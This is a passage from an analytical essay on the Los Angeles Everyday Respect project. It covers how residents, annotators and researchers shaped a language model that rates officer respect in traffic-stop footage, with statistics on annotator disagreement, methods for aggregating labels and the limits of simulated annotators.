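The study had only 60 participants, 29 of whom were between 18 and 21, so it can't show how most of Milwaukee's residents or officers would respond. But it shows that people can question the purpose of a tool without knowing how to build one. Haque and colleagues conclude that developers should involve affected communities at the earliest stage, when someone decides what problem the tool should solve. Their experiment did not test whether early involvement would have produced a better tool, because participants saw a finished prototype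 and no police department had agreed to act on their objections.

### The question that came before the consultation

Researchers call that early stage problem formulation. It means turning a broad aim into a question that can be answered with data, usually by choosing a measurable stand-in, such as the arrests used in risk scores. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants software to find good sales staff. "Good" is hard to measure, so the employer may settle for predicting sales figures. An applicant could then lose out because of that choice, even if the software predicts sales perfectly.

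Passi and Barocas spent six months with a company's data science team, observing among other things a project on car loans. They found that the people involved negotiated and revised the problem as they worked, and rarely did so with explicit attention to values. Fairness therefore depends partly on who takes part in those negotiations. In Los Angeles, different people made different choices:

| Choice | Who made it |
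|---|---|
| To study communication at traffic stops | The research team, in its 2022 award summary, and then the team and the city in a December 2022 agreement |
| Which features of communication matter | Residents and officers, through the consultation, alongside training materials and earlier research |
| How to define and score those features | The researchers, with feedback from annotators |
| Whether police should make so many stops for minor violations | Police leaders and public officials, outside the project |

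The December 2022 agreement required the team to present an analysis of how officer communication varied with the characteristics of the driver, the officer, the stop and the neighbourhood. The first wave of the survey came eleven months later, so residents could influence what counted as good communication but not the choice to study communication.

The survey's wording narrowed the discussion further by asking respondents to imagine that a stop had already happened, and for speeding, one of the less controversial reasons to pull someone over. A resident who thought police should not stop people over a broken tail light could have written that in the text box, but the survey did not ask about this. One interviewee did connect being white with being less likely to be pulled over, which concerns who gets stopped rather than how the officer speaks.

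In March 2022 the LAPD limited pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation as a reason to investigate something else. According to the LAPD's *Traffic Enforcement Alternatives* (2026), it did so in response to concerns about both how officers conducted stops for minor violations and how often they made them. Everyday Respect addressed the first concern, though the second was also well known at the time. Catalyst California, an advocacy group, argues in *Stop the Stops* that pretextual stops cause trauma, take money from residents through fines and do little for traffic safety. If so, making officers more courteous would remove only part of the harm.

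The annotators also rated whether each stop, "taken in its entirety", represented legitimate policing, so they could mark a polite stop as illegitimate. But each rating covered only one recorded encounter, and even consistently low scores would not show whether the city should prohibit that kind of stop or train officers to handle it differently.

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes that policymakers and the groups most vulnerable to unfair outcomes help map the causes of a problem, including delayed effects and feedback loops, before anyone chooses what a model should predict. In Los Angeles, such a map might have linked the number of minor stops to drivers' fear, and that fear to how they respond to an officer. Participants could then have discussed fewer stops and better communication as alternative ways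 to reduce the same harm.

*Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) adapts an idea from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her field to examine powerful people and institutions as well as those beneath them. Everyday Respect does this to some extent, because it examines the conduct of armed officials, whereas many police tools estimate the risk that a member of the public poses. However, it also rates drivers, and the officials it examines are the officers at the roadside. Studying up more fully would mean also measuring the decisions of commanders, who determine how many stops to make and where.

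### Reasons to keep the question narrow

There is a good case for the narrower question. Officers make around a thousand stops a day, so better communication could help many drivers long before the city settles its policy on pretextual stops. Even if a city ended those stops, its officers would still pull over dangerous drivers, who are also entitled to respect. *Police as Policymakers* adds that political scientists who study representation have mostly compared public preferences with the laws governments pass, and have paid less attention to how officials deliver policy face to face. On this view, an officer's conduct is part of what the public receives from its government, so it deserves study in its own right.

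A narrow question is also easier to answer. The researchers can define an insult and count how often it occurs, but they can't determine from footage how much crime prevention would justify a given number of intrusive stops. They also depended on the LAPD for the recordings, which the department might have withheld from a study of whether it should make these stops at all. That dependence explains the choice of question better than it justifies it, because choosing questions on that basis would let the department rule out the ones that threaten it most.

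The narrow measures can still help answer the wider question. Arnold Ventures gave members of the team $1,059,829 to compare stops before and after the 2022 limit on pretextual stops, using both police records and footage. The sampled year includes about six months on each side of the change. If searches fell sharply and officers found almost as much contraband as before, that would suggest many of the earlier searches had achieved little. Residents who want fewer stops could use such a result, even though the survey had no question about whether they wanted fewer.

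## Recruiting and training people to label police footage

A list of things to look for becomes training data only after people watch the footage and record what they see. In Los Angeles, this took 42 annotators about 13,000 hours, according to Everyday Respect, and they finished in August 2025. Key, in *How researchers are learning what makes police stops feel respectful*, counts 43 annotators, and Graham and colleagues count 44. The sample of about 1,000 stops included nearly 700 hours of footage, so each hour took almost 19 hours of work.

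It took so long because annotators went through the footage several times:

1. They corrected the automatic transcript and marked who was speaking.
2. They tagged officers, civilians and important objects.
3. They noted each person's apparent race, gender and age.
4. They recorded what each side did, what emotions people showed and how the stop ended.
5. They rated respect and explained their ratings in writing.

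The team had one annotator record a driver's apparent race and another judge how the officer behaved. Raters therefore don't write down a driver's race just before they score the officer, although they can still see the driver.

Some stops were unusable. A few turned out not to be traffic stops, and in others the only recording came from an officer who never dealt with the driver. Graham and colleagues ended up with 5,941 annotations covering 899 stops.

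Annotators' wages came to roughly $600,000, or about $600 a stop. Golazizian and colleagues report hourly rates from $17.28 for undergraduates to $30 for experienced professionals. Even at $30 an hour, 13,000 hours would cost $390,000, so the $600,000 probably includes paid training, meetings or payroll costs.

### Who the project hired

The team looked for annotators who varied in race, gender and age, and tried especially hard to find people with a history of arrest and people who had worked in law enforcement. It found many of the people with arrest histories through Homeboy Industries, a Los Angeles organisation that helps people leave gangs and rebuild their lives after prison. The LAPD and the university's Safe Communities Institute referred the former officers.

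Both routes favour certain kinds of people. Someone who comes through Homeboy Industries has joined a re-entry programme and is probably looking for steady work, and may see the police differently from someone who avoids such programmes. The LAPD was suggesting people to judge its own officers, so it was unlikely to suggest its harshest critics. These people's ratings are still honest reactions to the footage, but it would be misleading to describe them as the view of everyone with an arrest record, or of former officers in general.

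Pay and working conditions also affected who could take part. In a May 2025 job advertisement titled *Resource Employee*, USC offered $22 to $30 an hour and welcomed people who had been incarcerated, had not finished high school or spoke English as a second language. Applicants still needed a résumé and a cover letter, and USC preferred people who could work shifts of six or seven hours in downtown Los Angeles. In a second advertisement with the same title, for people with law enforcement experience, USC offered $27 to $30 an hour and flexible hours for anyone still working in the field. Golazizian and colleagues explain that wages depended on experience, which is common. The project also wanted people who knew what it was like to be arrested, but USC advertised no higher minimum for them.

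The location may have mattered more than the pay. The LAPD did not allow raw footage to leave its headquarters, so annotators did all their work there. A retired officer might feel at home in the building, but the prospect of spending whole days there probably put off some people who had been arrested.

The team has since made it easier to take part. USC's *Resource Employee* (2026) advertised remote roles and especially sought people who had been incarcerated or had worked in law enforcement. All participants must sign nondisclosure and media policy agreements. This secrecy is reasonable because the drivers in the footage never agreed to let strangers watch them. But it also means that an annotator who notices a pattern of bad stops can't freely tell neighbours or a reporter, which is another reason annotators can resemble their communities without acting on their behalf.

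### Shared definitions and separate judgements

Before they saw any LAPD footage, annotators completed a five-hour training programme. They studied the definitions in the manual, practised on publicly available police videos under supervision and learned how to cope with distressing material. They needed the last part because the researchers had deliberately chosen equal numbers of stops with and without a search, and the sample includes 40 cases in which an officer pointed a firearm at someone and 415 in which officers handcuffed someone.

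Most labelling projects train annotators to agree, and treat low inter-rater reliability (how closely different people's labels match) as a sign that the instructions are unclear. The Los Angeles team wanted annotators to agree on what respect means, but not necessarily on whether a given officer showed it. For example, two annotators might both accept that a respectful officer explains the reason for a stop, but disagree about whether a muttered "you were speeding" is enough.

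Graham and colleagues wanted to avoid what the anthropologist Charles Goodwin called "professional vision", the way of seeing that a profession teaches its members. One of Goodwin's examples was the 1992 trial of the LAPD officers who beat Rodney King, where defence experts took jurors through the video and encouraged them to see the blows as trained responses to King's movements. Annotators who learned to watch footage as police officers do might likewise stop noticing what had troubled them at first.

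After the initial session, the team trained annotators in small groups of people with similar backgrounds. The team hoped this would make annotators more open about contentious subjects and less likely to talk people with different experiences out of their views. If a retired sergeant convinced the rest of a diverse panel that a sharp tone keeps officers safe, the panel's ratings would be similar despite its members' different backgrounds.

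Annotators trained in separate groups can still influence others who share their background. Suppose two annotators with arrest records train together and one persuades the other that officers are usually polite. Their ratings will then be more alike than those of two strangers with arrest records, and a researcher could mistake the effect of one conversation for a community's view. Annotators in separate groups also rate the footage without hearing the other side's reasons, which makes sense if the aim is to measure the views they already hold. A city that wanted to agree on a standard of respectful conduct would probably want former officers and people with arrest records to discuss the footage together.

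During each annotator's first weeks, the team also held weekly check-ins to discuss corrupted files, ambiguous items and emotional fatigue. The researchers used this feedback to revise the definitions and the training, so annotators could influence the measures as well as apply them. Changing a definition partway through can make earlier and later labels harder to compare, but keeping a confusing one would have been worse.

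### How much a rating depends on the rater

To separate the influence of the annotator from that of the video, Graham and colleagues treated every rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = average + video effect + annotator effect + residual

The video effect is how far a video's ratings tend to fall above or below the average, whoever rates it. The annotator effect is how far one person's ratings tend to fall above or below the average, whatever the video. The residual is the part of a rating's difference from the average that neither effect explains.

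For example, the average rating of officers' respect was 4.0 out of 5. Suppose a video of a curt officer has an effect of −0.8 and a strict annotator has an effect of −0.5. The expected rating is 4.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.7. If the annotator gives the officer a 3, the residual is 0.3.

The researchers estimated how much each part varied. An annotator share of zero would mean that all annotators were equally strict on average. The share is:

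annotator share = annotator variance ÷ (video variance + annotator variance + residual variance)

If the variances were 0.25 for videos, 0.25 for annotators and 0.20 for the residual, the annotator share would be 0.25 ÷ 0.70, or 36%. These figures are invented, but their total is close to the actual variance of the officer respect ratings.

| | Subjective items | Objective items |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators judged | Respect shown by the officer and by the driver, how threatened each seemed to feel, and whether the stop was legitimate policing | Whether officers searched a person, and whether they found contraband |
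| Videos | 295 | 903 |
| Annotations | 813 | 2,088 |
| Variation between annotators | Substantial, and on some items as large as the variation between videos or larger | Low |

This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects ratings of respect, but it doesn't show how much of the variation reflects different views of policing. The annotator effect measures only a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. If one annotator objects to a sharp tone and another objects to questions about where the driver lives, they might disagree about dozens of stops and still give the same average rating. Their annotator effects would then be identical, and their disagreement would go into the residual, together with carelessness and chance. The analysis can therefore miss the kind of disagreement that a diverse panel is supposed to reveal.

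The annotator share also depends on which videos the researchers chose. If most of the stops are fairly polite, the videos differ little from one another, so differences in annotators' strictness make up more of the total variation in ratings. The same annotators would account for a smaller share in a sample with more very good and very bad stops.

Part of the agreement on objective items comes from how the researchers handled unclear answers. Annotators could answer that something was not obvious from the video or that they were uncertain, and the researchers excluded those answers. They also excluded contraband answers from annotators who had not reported a search. This left 1,186 of the 2,088 annotations for searches and 559 for contraband. An annotator who couldn't tell whether a search had happened therefore didn't count as disagreeing with one who was sure. People probably do agree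 more about searches than about respect, but the gap may be smaller than it looks.

### Which annotators gave higher ratings

Golazizian and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to find that an annotator's group predicted ratings of respect, while the annotator's age, gender and race did not. This type of model estimates the influence of known characteristics, such as group, while allowing for each annotator's personal tendency. They also adjusted for the apparent characteristics of the driver and officer, including race, gender, accent and type of car.

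The main text gives a group effect of 0.541 for ratings of officers and 0.501 for ratings of drivers, but doesn't define which groups these numbers compare. An appendix is clearer, comparing police-affiliated and justice-system-impacted annotators with the other Los Angeles residents, whom the project calls non-affiliated. The table shows how many points higher each group's ratings were than those of non-affiliated residents on the five-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

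| Group, compared with non-affiliated annotators | Ratings of officers | Ratings of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 0.53 higher (0.14 to 0.91) | 0.84 higher (0.20 to 1.47) |
| Justice-system-impacted | 0.55 higher (0.21 to 0.90) | 0.17 higher (−0.46 to 0.81) |

The two numbers in the main text are close to the midpoints of these pairs, but averaging each pair would hide a large difference. Police-affiliated annotators rated drivers much higher than other residents did, while there was no clear evidence that justice-system-impacted annotators did the same.

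As expected, police-affiliated annotators rated officers higher than other residents did. More surprisingly, people who had been arrested also rated officers as more respectful than other residents did, and former officers were generous in rating drivers. Golazizian and colleagues take these two results as a sign of how complex and subjective judgements of respect are. Former officers and people with arrest records may have seen much worse encounters than the average resident, so an ordinary stop looks polite by comparison. Recruitment could also explain the results, if people who are willing to spend weeks at police headquarters think better of the police than others with similar histories.

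In the same model, officers scored about 0.34 points lower when the driver had a foreign accent, a smaller difference than the half-point gap between groups of annotators. If a department had mostly non-affiliated residents rate one year's stops and mostly former officers rate the next year's, its officers could appear to have become more respectful even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

Comparing groups of drivers within a single year is safer if a similar mix of annotators rates each group, because a strict annotator then lowers both groups' scores. Some of the project's public findings are comparisons of this kind. LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops* reports that in stops without a search, officers were more respectful to Black drivers than to Hispanic drivers, and more respectful to drivers who looked wealthier. However, using a similar mix of annotators would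 not remove a bias that most of them shared.

### What two people can show about a group

The ratings in this model came from 27 annotators, fewer than the project's full panel:

| | Police-affiliated | Non-affiliated | Justice-system-impacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Annotations | 300 | 872 | 190 |
| Average rating of officers | 3.69 | 3.61 | 4.07 |
| Average rating of drivers | 3.97 | 3.65 | 4.03 |

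The two justice-system-impacted annotators supplied 190 annotations, or about 95 each. That is plenty to establish how strict those two people are, but it is very little evidence of how other people with arrest records would rate the same stops. Another hundred ratings from the same two people would only make the estimate of their own strictness more precise.

A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. The standard error of a group's average, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from the true average for that population, is:

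standard error = standard deviation between annotators ÷ √(number of annotators)

Suppose that ratings from annotators within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows as the group shrinks, because a small group gives a poor estimate of how much annotators differ. The factor is about 2.1 for 20 people and 12.7 for two.

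| Annotators in the group | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | ±4.5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | ±0.6 |
| 9 | 0.17 | ±0.4 |
| 20 | 0.11 | ±0.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | ±0.1 |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, so an interval of plus or minus 4.5 points around two people's average covers every possible score. The average therefore can't show what people with arrest records think as a group.

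A statistician could defend a narrower interval by assuming that people with arrest records vary about as much as the other annotators, and estimating the spread from everyone's labels. With a spread of 0.5, the interval for two people falls to about plus or minus 0.7. Mixed-effects models pool information similarly, which helps explain why the published intervals are much narrower than 4.5 points. But 0.7 is still larger than the estimated difference of 0.55, and the assumption may be wrong. Someone arrested once at a protest and someone who spent ten years in prison would both be in this group, and they may well disagree more than two residents chosen at random.

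In the published results, the confidence interval for ratings of officers is slightly narrower for the two justice-system-impacted annotators than for the five police-affiliated annotators, although a smaller group would normally have a wider interval. The model's adjustments may explain this, but it is a reason to be cautious about the apparent precision. On a simple average, police-affiliated annotators rated officers only 0.08 points higher than non-affiliated annotators did, but the difference is 0.53 points after adjustment. Some change is reasonable because the groups did not all rate the same stops, but this is a large correction for a group of five people.

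The finding that age, gender and race did not predict ratings needs similar caution, because with only 27 annotators the model could easily miss a moderate difference between, for example, older and younger people. In the project's interviews, Black and Latino residents were more likely to associate traffic stops with violence, while white residents worried more about an expensive ticket. These differences may disappear when people rate someone else's stop on a five-point scale, but the panel is too small to establish that.

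It is also unclear who counted as police-affiliated. Golazizian and colleagues define the group as people with law enforcement experience, but one example prompt for their model describes an annotator affiliated with law enforcement personally or through family. If the group included officers' relatives, fewer than five of its members had worked as police.

### Recruiting more people on a limited budget

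Graham and colleagues would prefer a panel of hundreds, but they acknowledge that limited budgets push developers towards smaller, non-random groups. They propose targeted recruitment, which means deciding which differences in experience matter most and making sure the panel includes them.

The case for targeted recruitment is strong. If 1% of a city's adults had worked in law enforcement, a random sample of 40 residents would most likely include none of them. Targeting also makes better use of the same number of people. If the 27 annotators had been divided into three groups of nine, the interval for justice-system-impacted annotators in the calculation above would have shrunk from ±4.5 points to ±0.4, while the interval for non-affiliated annotators would have widened from ±0.2 to ±0.4. But targeting can be hard to achieve. The Los Angeles team tried to recruit people with arrest records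 and still ended up with a small group.

Graham and colleagues propose recruiting in two stages. A small panel first rates footage, and researchers look at where its members disagree. The researchers then recruit more people who seem likely to hold those different views, which spends money where another opinion is most useful. But they can find only the disagreements that exist within the first panel. If no panel member had ever been stopped while driving without legal immigration status, for example, the researchers might never learn that such drivers hear a routine question about identification as a threat.

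A larger panel need not cost much more in wages, because the team could divide the same work among more people. Dividing 13,000 hours among 42 annotators gives each about 310 hours, compared with about 43 hours each for 300 annotators. Training 300 people for five hours at $25 an hour would cost $37,500, which is small compared with $600,000. Finding, supervising and supporting so many people would probably be harder than paying them, especially if they all had to work at police headquarters.

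The project's newer recruitment moves in this direction. In its 2026 advertisement, USC offered paid annotators 30 to 120 hours of work in total. It also invited research participants, who watch footage of two to five stops and receive gift cards worth $50 to $100. Someone with a full-time job or young children could manage that more easily than months of shifts downtown.

Short commitments also have drawbacks. A person who rates three stops after a brief orientation gets much less practice with the definitions, and three ratings are too few to tell a strict rater from one who happened to see three rude officers. Researchers can accept this if they only want the average view of a large group, but it is a bigger problem if they want a model to learn how each person judges.

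The wider search may also weaken the panel's connection to Los Angeles. In an invitation to take part in the study, Graham asks only that participants be adults living in the United States. Someone in Ohio with an arrest record may have much in common with someone arrested in South Los Angeles, and including both would help show whether views of respect differ between places. But if researchers combined ratings from both places, they could no longer describe the result as the view of the city whose officers appear in the footage.

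## Turning annotators' disagreement into a model

Annotators may give the same stop different scores, while the people who use a model often want a single score. The best-known earlier study of respect in police footage, *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017), averaged the raters' scores. It covered 981 traffic stops that police in Oakland, California, made in April 2014. Seventy people rated 414 remarks by officers for respect, politeness, friendliness, formality and impartiality. The raters read each remark and whatever the driver had said just before it, without knowing the driver's race. At least ten people rated each remark.

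They then built a statistical model that predicted the averages from features of the officer's wording, such as apologies, thanks and informal titles like "bro", and applied it to all 36,738 remarks in the footage. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers, even after the researchers allowed for the officer's race, any search and the outcome of the stop. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth.

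Averaging suited that question, because a strict panel would have lowered the scores for both groups of drivers. The model also predicted the respect ratings about as well as a typical rater matched the others. But the raters agreed less than the published figures might suggest. Voigt and colleagues report reliability between 0.73 and 0.91, using a measure that rises with the number of raters. If they calculated it over ten raters, any two raters' scores correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.5. The averages can't show whether their disagreements were related to their own experience of the police.

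### One stop, several scores

Suppose five annotators rate how respectful an officer was in the same stop. Three non-affiliated residents and one police-affiliated annotator give the officer 4 out of 5, and one justice-system-impacted annotator gives the officer 1. The police department reviews any stop that scores below 3.2.

| Rule | Score | Does the department review the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | No |
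| Average of the five annotators | (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 3.4 | No |
| Average of the three groups | (4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.0 | Yes |
| Soft label, which keeps the spread of ratings | 80% chance of a 4, 20% chance of a 1 | Only if someone adds another rule |

Every row uses the same annotators and ratings, so more careful labelling would not settle which rule is right, and someone has to choose. Majority vote and a simple average give the most influence to the group with the most annotators. Weighting each group equally keeps a small group from being outvoted, but makes the score depend heavily on a few people. In the Los Angeles panel, equal weighting would give each of the two justice-system-impacted annotators ten times the influence of each non-affiliated resident.

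The low rating in this example is invented. The real justice-system-impacted annotators rated officers higher than the other groups did, so equal weighting would have raised the average score for officers from about 3.69 to 3.79. Equal weighting can therefore make a model less critical of the police, even when a city adopts it to make the model more critical.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a further problem with majority vote. Different annotators usually label different examples, so one panel may find a phrase offensive while another accepts the same phrase in a similar sentence. A model trained on the majority labels then gets contradictory examples, even if every annotator was consistent.

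Soft labels preserve the disagreement but not who disagreed. A 20% chance of a 1 looks the same whether the dissenter was a former officer or someone with an arrest record. Researchers now often treat predicting the spread of labels and predicting each annotator's own label as separate problems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that had a task for each.

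### Predicting individual annotators

Davani and colleagues built a model that predicts the label each annotator would give. A shared network processes the text, and a separate final layer for each annotator makes the prediction. The developer can wait until the model has made all its predictions before choosing how to combine them.

They tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. A majority vote of the predicted labels matched the annotators' real majority better than a model trained directly on majority labels did. The F1 scores were 59.5 and 57.3 out of 100. F1 is higher when a model finds more of the hateful posts and mislabels fewer of the others. The extra outputs added only about two minutes to a 20-minute training run. Disagreement among the outputs also matched real disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence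 did, which could help a developer send contested cases to a person.

But the method needs many labels from each annotator. On a second dataset, about emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and the model beat the simpler model on only two of six emotions. Without those annotators, it did better on four, though the results still largely overlapped. In Los Angeles, 27 annotators produced 1,362 annotations of respect, or about 50 each, which is probably far too few for this method.

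*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) made the choice of viewpoint explicit. Its system also predicts how individual annotators would respond, and the user decides how many members of a 12-person jury should be, for example, women or Black. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every member's rating and reports the median jury's score. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. In the example above, if every justice-system-impacted juror would give a 1 and everyone else a 4, a jury with three such jurors would score 3.25, while a jury with four would score 3.0 and trigger a review.

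Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data, and changed about 14% of a standard model's decisions. Decisions were more likely to change for comments on which the original annotators had disagreed.

Gordon and colleagues warn that a user could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a company could blame the jury for its own policies. They also worry about treating a group as though all its members think alike. Their software therefore rejects any request for more members of a group than the data contains, so it would not have let anyone fill four jury seats from the two justice-system-impacted people in Los Angeles.

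More recent methods need less data from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains a model on the groups. It reports better results than majority vote or a separate model for each annotator, and uses less computing power than the separate models. The grouping could also test the categories a project starts with. If people with arrest records were scattered across the groups, their shared history would be a poor guide to how they judge. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model could predict particular annotators' labels from examples in its prompt, without further training.

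### How the Los Angeles model works

Golazizian and colleagues built a multi-perspective model, which is trained to predict how different annotators or groups would judge the same example. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that anyone can download. The model takes the transcript of a stop and a description of an annotator, then produces a rating from 1 to 5 and a short rationale.

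The researchers first tried prompts alone. One prompt included no information about the annotator, another gave the annotator's group, and a third added age, race and gender. A fourth also included the apparent demographics of the officer or driver. The third worked best, but the model still predicted ratings and rationales poorly without training.

The next step was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the correct answer more likely. Here, the correct answer was the rating and rationale that the annotator described in the prompt had given. In the five-annotator example, the same transcript would appear five times, each time with a description of a different annotator. The model would learn to give a rating of 4 for four of the annotators and 1 for the fifth.

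To judge the rationales, the researchers wrote a rubric with over 30 items for officers. It covers emotion, such as warmth or needless escalation; professionalism, such as a greeting or a mocking tone; and communication, such as explaining the stop or interrupting. Other items record circumstances, such as a driver making threats. A larger language model, Llama 3 70B, reads each rationale and answers yes or no to whether it mentions each item.

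The researchers then compare the judge's answers for the model's rationale with those for the annotator's. Suppose the annotator complained that the officer gave no reason for the stop and kept interrupting, while the model's rationale listed the missing reason and the lack of a greeting. One of the model's two points matches one of the annotator's two, so the model's F1 score is roughly 50%.

The last step was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The researchers built the pairs in two ways:

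- **From annotators' disagreements.** The answer of the annotator in the prompt is preferred to other annotators' answers about the same stop. A rating of 1 would therefore be preferred under one description and rejected under another.
- **From the rubric.** An annotator's rationale, or a paraphrase of it, is preferred to a machine-written one that matches it badly. The researchers also rejected rationales that credited someone with warmth or empathy the annotator had not mentioned. This produced 10,612 pairs.

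The table shows the results for officers. Rating error is the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, so lower is better, while a higher rationale score is better.

| Annotators | Rating error after fine-tuning | Rationale score after fine-tuning | Rationale score after adding rubric pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice-system-impacted | 0.35 | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Non-affiliated | 0.57 | 64.0% | 66.4% |
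| Police-affiliated | 0.74 | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| All | about 0.58 | 65.3% | 67.4% |

The overall rating error is an estimate that weights each group by its share of the annotations. Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. Training on rubric pairs then raised the rationale score by about two points. It also lowered the rating error to 0.70 for police-affiliated annotators but raised it to 0.64 for non-affiliated ones, who make up most of the panel.

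For drivers, the overall rationale score rose from 68.1% to 69.9% with the rubric pairs. For justice-system-impacted annotators, the rating error was 0.40 and the rationale score was 73.2%. Results for police-affiliated annotators were better with pairs built from human disagreements, which gave an error of 0.46 and a rationale score of 76%. For non-affiliated annotators, the untrained model's rationales about drivers were about as good as the final model's.

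The same rubric and judge helped to select the training pairs and then scored the resulting rationales. Human annotators checked the judge, but some of the two-point improvement may still come from the model learning to write what the judge scores highly. The rubric also limits what counts as a good explanation. Residents had complained about questions implying that they did not belong in a neighbourhood, but the rubric has no separate item for these. The closest item covers insulting or biased language, which a politely worded question might not trigger.

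### A group's perspective or two people's habits

Golazizian and colleagues found that preference training after fine-tuning helped most for justice-system-impacted annotators, and they take this to show the value of modelling different perspectives. But the predictions for that group cover only two people. The researchers split the data by conversation, using 80% of conversations for training and 10% for testing. This keeps test transcripts out of the training data, but the same annotators can appear in both sets. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts the ratings of people whose other ratings it was trained on, which is much easier than predicting those of a stranger with a similar history.

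The test set was also small. If it contained a tenth of each group's annotations, it had about 19 from the two justice-system-impacted people and 30 from the police-affiliated group.

The trained model's rating error may be low mainly because the model learned that these two people usually give officers a 4. Their ratings of officers averaged 4.07, with a standard deviation of 0.63. Since every rating is a whole number, a program that ignored the transcript and always answered 4 would have an average error of at most 0.40 on their ratings, compared with 0.35 for the trained model.

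The prompts make such habits easy to learn because they include age, race and gender as well as group. Unless the two people share all three, the description is almost enough to identify the annotator. A constant answer explains the rationale score less easily, but a person who nearly always comments on the officer's greeting would also be easy to imitate.

Other research suggests that annotators' individual habits predict their ratings better than group membership does. In the jury experiment, the average error on a five-point toxicity scale was 0.90 when the model had no information about the annotators, 0.81 when it was given their groups and 0.61 when it was also given their individual identities. About two-thirds of the improvement came from adding the individual identities. For Los Angeles, a better test would leave some annotators out of training entirely and see whether the group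 label helped to predict their ratings. With only two people in a group, that would mean using one person's ratings to predict the other's.

### Asking a language model to stand in for people

People with arrest records are hard to recruit, so a developer might ask a language model to answer as one. Researchers have tested this approach on demographic groups, and the results were discouraging for the groups that developers would most want to simulate.

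*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 annotators who had rated the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts. Without a demographic profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile improved the match for nearly all the base models, which have learned only to continue text. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, a profile improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator reduced their match with real Black annotators' offensiveness ratings by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

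The models exaggerated a real difference between Black annotators' ratings and the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts as 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Politeness is the closest of the three tasks to respect, and on that task the profiles did not reduce the match for any minority group. However, the models initially rated emails as much less polite than people did, and the profiles mostly raised their ratings. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. The improvement therefore came mainly from correcting a general error.

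Two other studies found similar weaknesses. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that demographic prompts sometimes shift predictions in the wrong direction, and concludes that such prompts are no substitute for annotators from the group being simulated. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that when models described themselves as Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, their answers varied less than for other racial and ethnic groups and used more words that marked them as members of that group.

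In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for simulation. They asked models what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, then compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. One person's opinion is a noisy measure of what a whole group thinks, so a model's guess about people with arrest records could also be closer to that group's average than the ratings of two people from it.

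But there are reasons to doubt this would work in Los Angeles. In a second dataset, Amin and colleagues found that the error grew as groups became more specific, and was generally larger for less common groups. People also did better than most models at predicting how non-binary people's judgements would differ from men's. Los Angeles residents with arrest records are a specific group, and rating respect in a traffic stop is different from rating toxic comments. To check the simulation, the developer would have to collect ratings from many real members of the group, which the developer hoped to avoid.

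Simulation also loses what participants contribute beyond their annotations. The Los Angeles annotators told the researchers when a definition was confusing, but a simulated annotator would probably have applied it anyway. Amin and colleagues accept that some high-stakes decisions need direct participation to be legitimate, however accurate the estimates are.

### What the model leaves out and what its user can choose

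Even with a larger panel, the Los Angeles model would miss some of the evidence, because annotators watched the videos but the model reads only transcripts. A transcript of "Step out of the car for me" doesn't show whether the officer asked calmly or shouted. Stanford's *Body-Worn Camera Research* describes work which found that officers' tone, as well as their word choice, differs with the race of the person they are talking to. A model that reads only text could therefore miss a racial disparity by giving two drivers' stops the same score when one driver was treated worse. Golazizian and colleagues plan to add sound and images.

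The group labels are also crude. For example, a former officer who was later arrested could belong to two groups. Golazizian and colleagues acknowledge that people within each group differ a great deal and that conditioning a model on group labels could reinforce stereotypes.

Finally, whoever writes the prompt chooses whose view to see. A police supervisor who asks only how a former officer would rate a stop won't see that other annotators disagreed.

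Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out alternatives. A police department could similarly publish its weighting rule and its threshold for review before scoring any stops. This would make it harder to choose the rule after seeing which officers it flags.

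## Who decides how a finished model is used

A department that published its weighting rule and review threshold would open those two choices to the public. It would still have to decide whether to adopt the model, when to stop using it, and what to do about an officer with low scores. The people who label footage seldom take part in these decisions. The table shows who has taken part in them for Everyday Respect, and who made or would make them.

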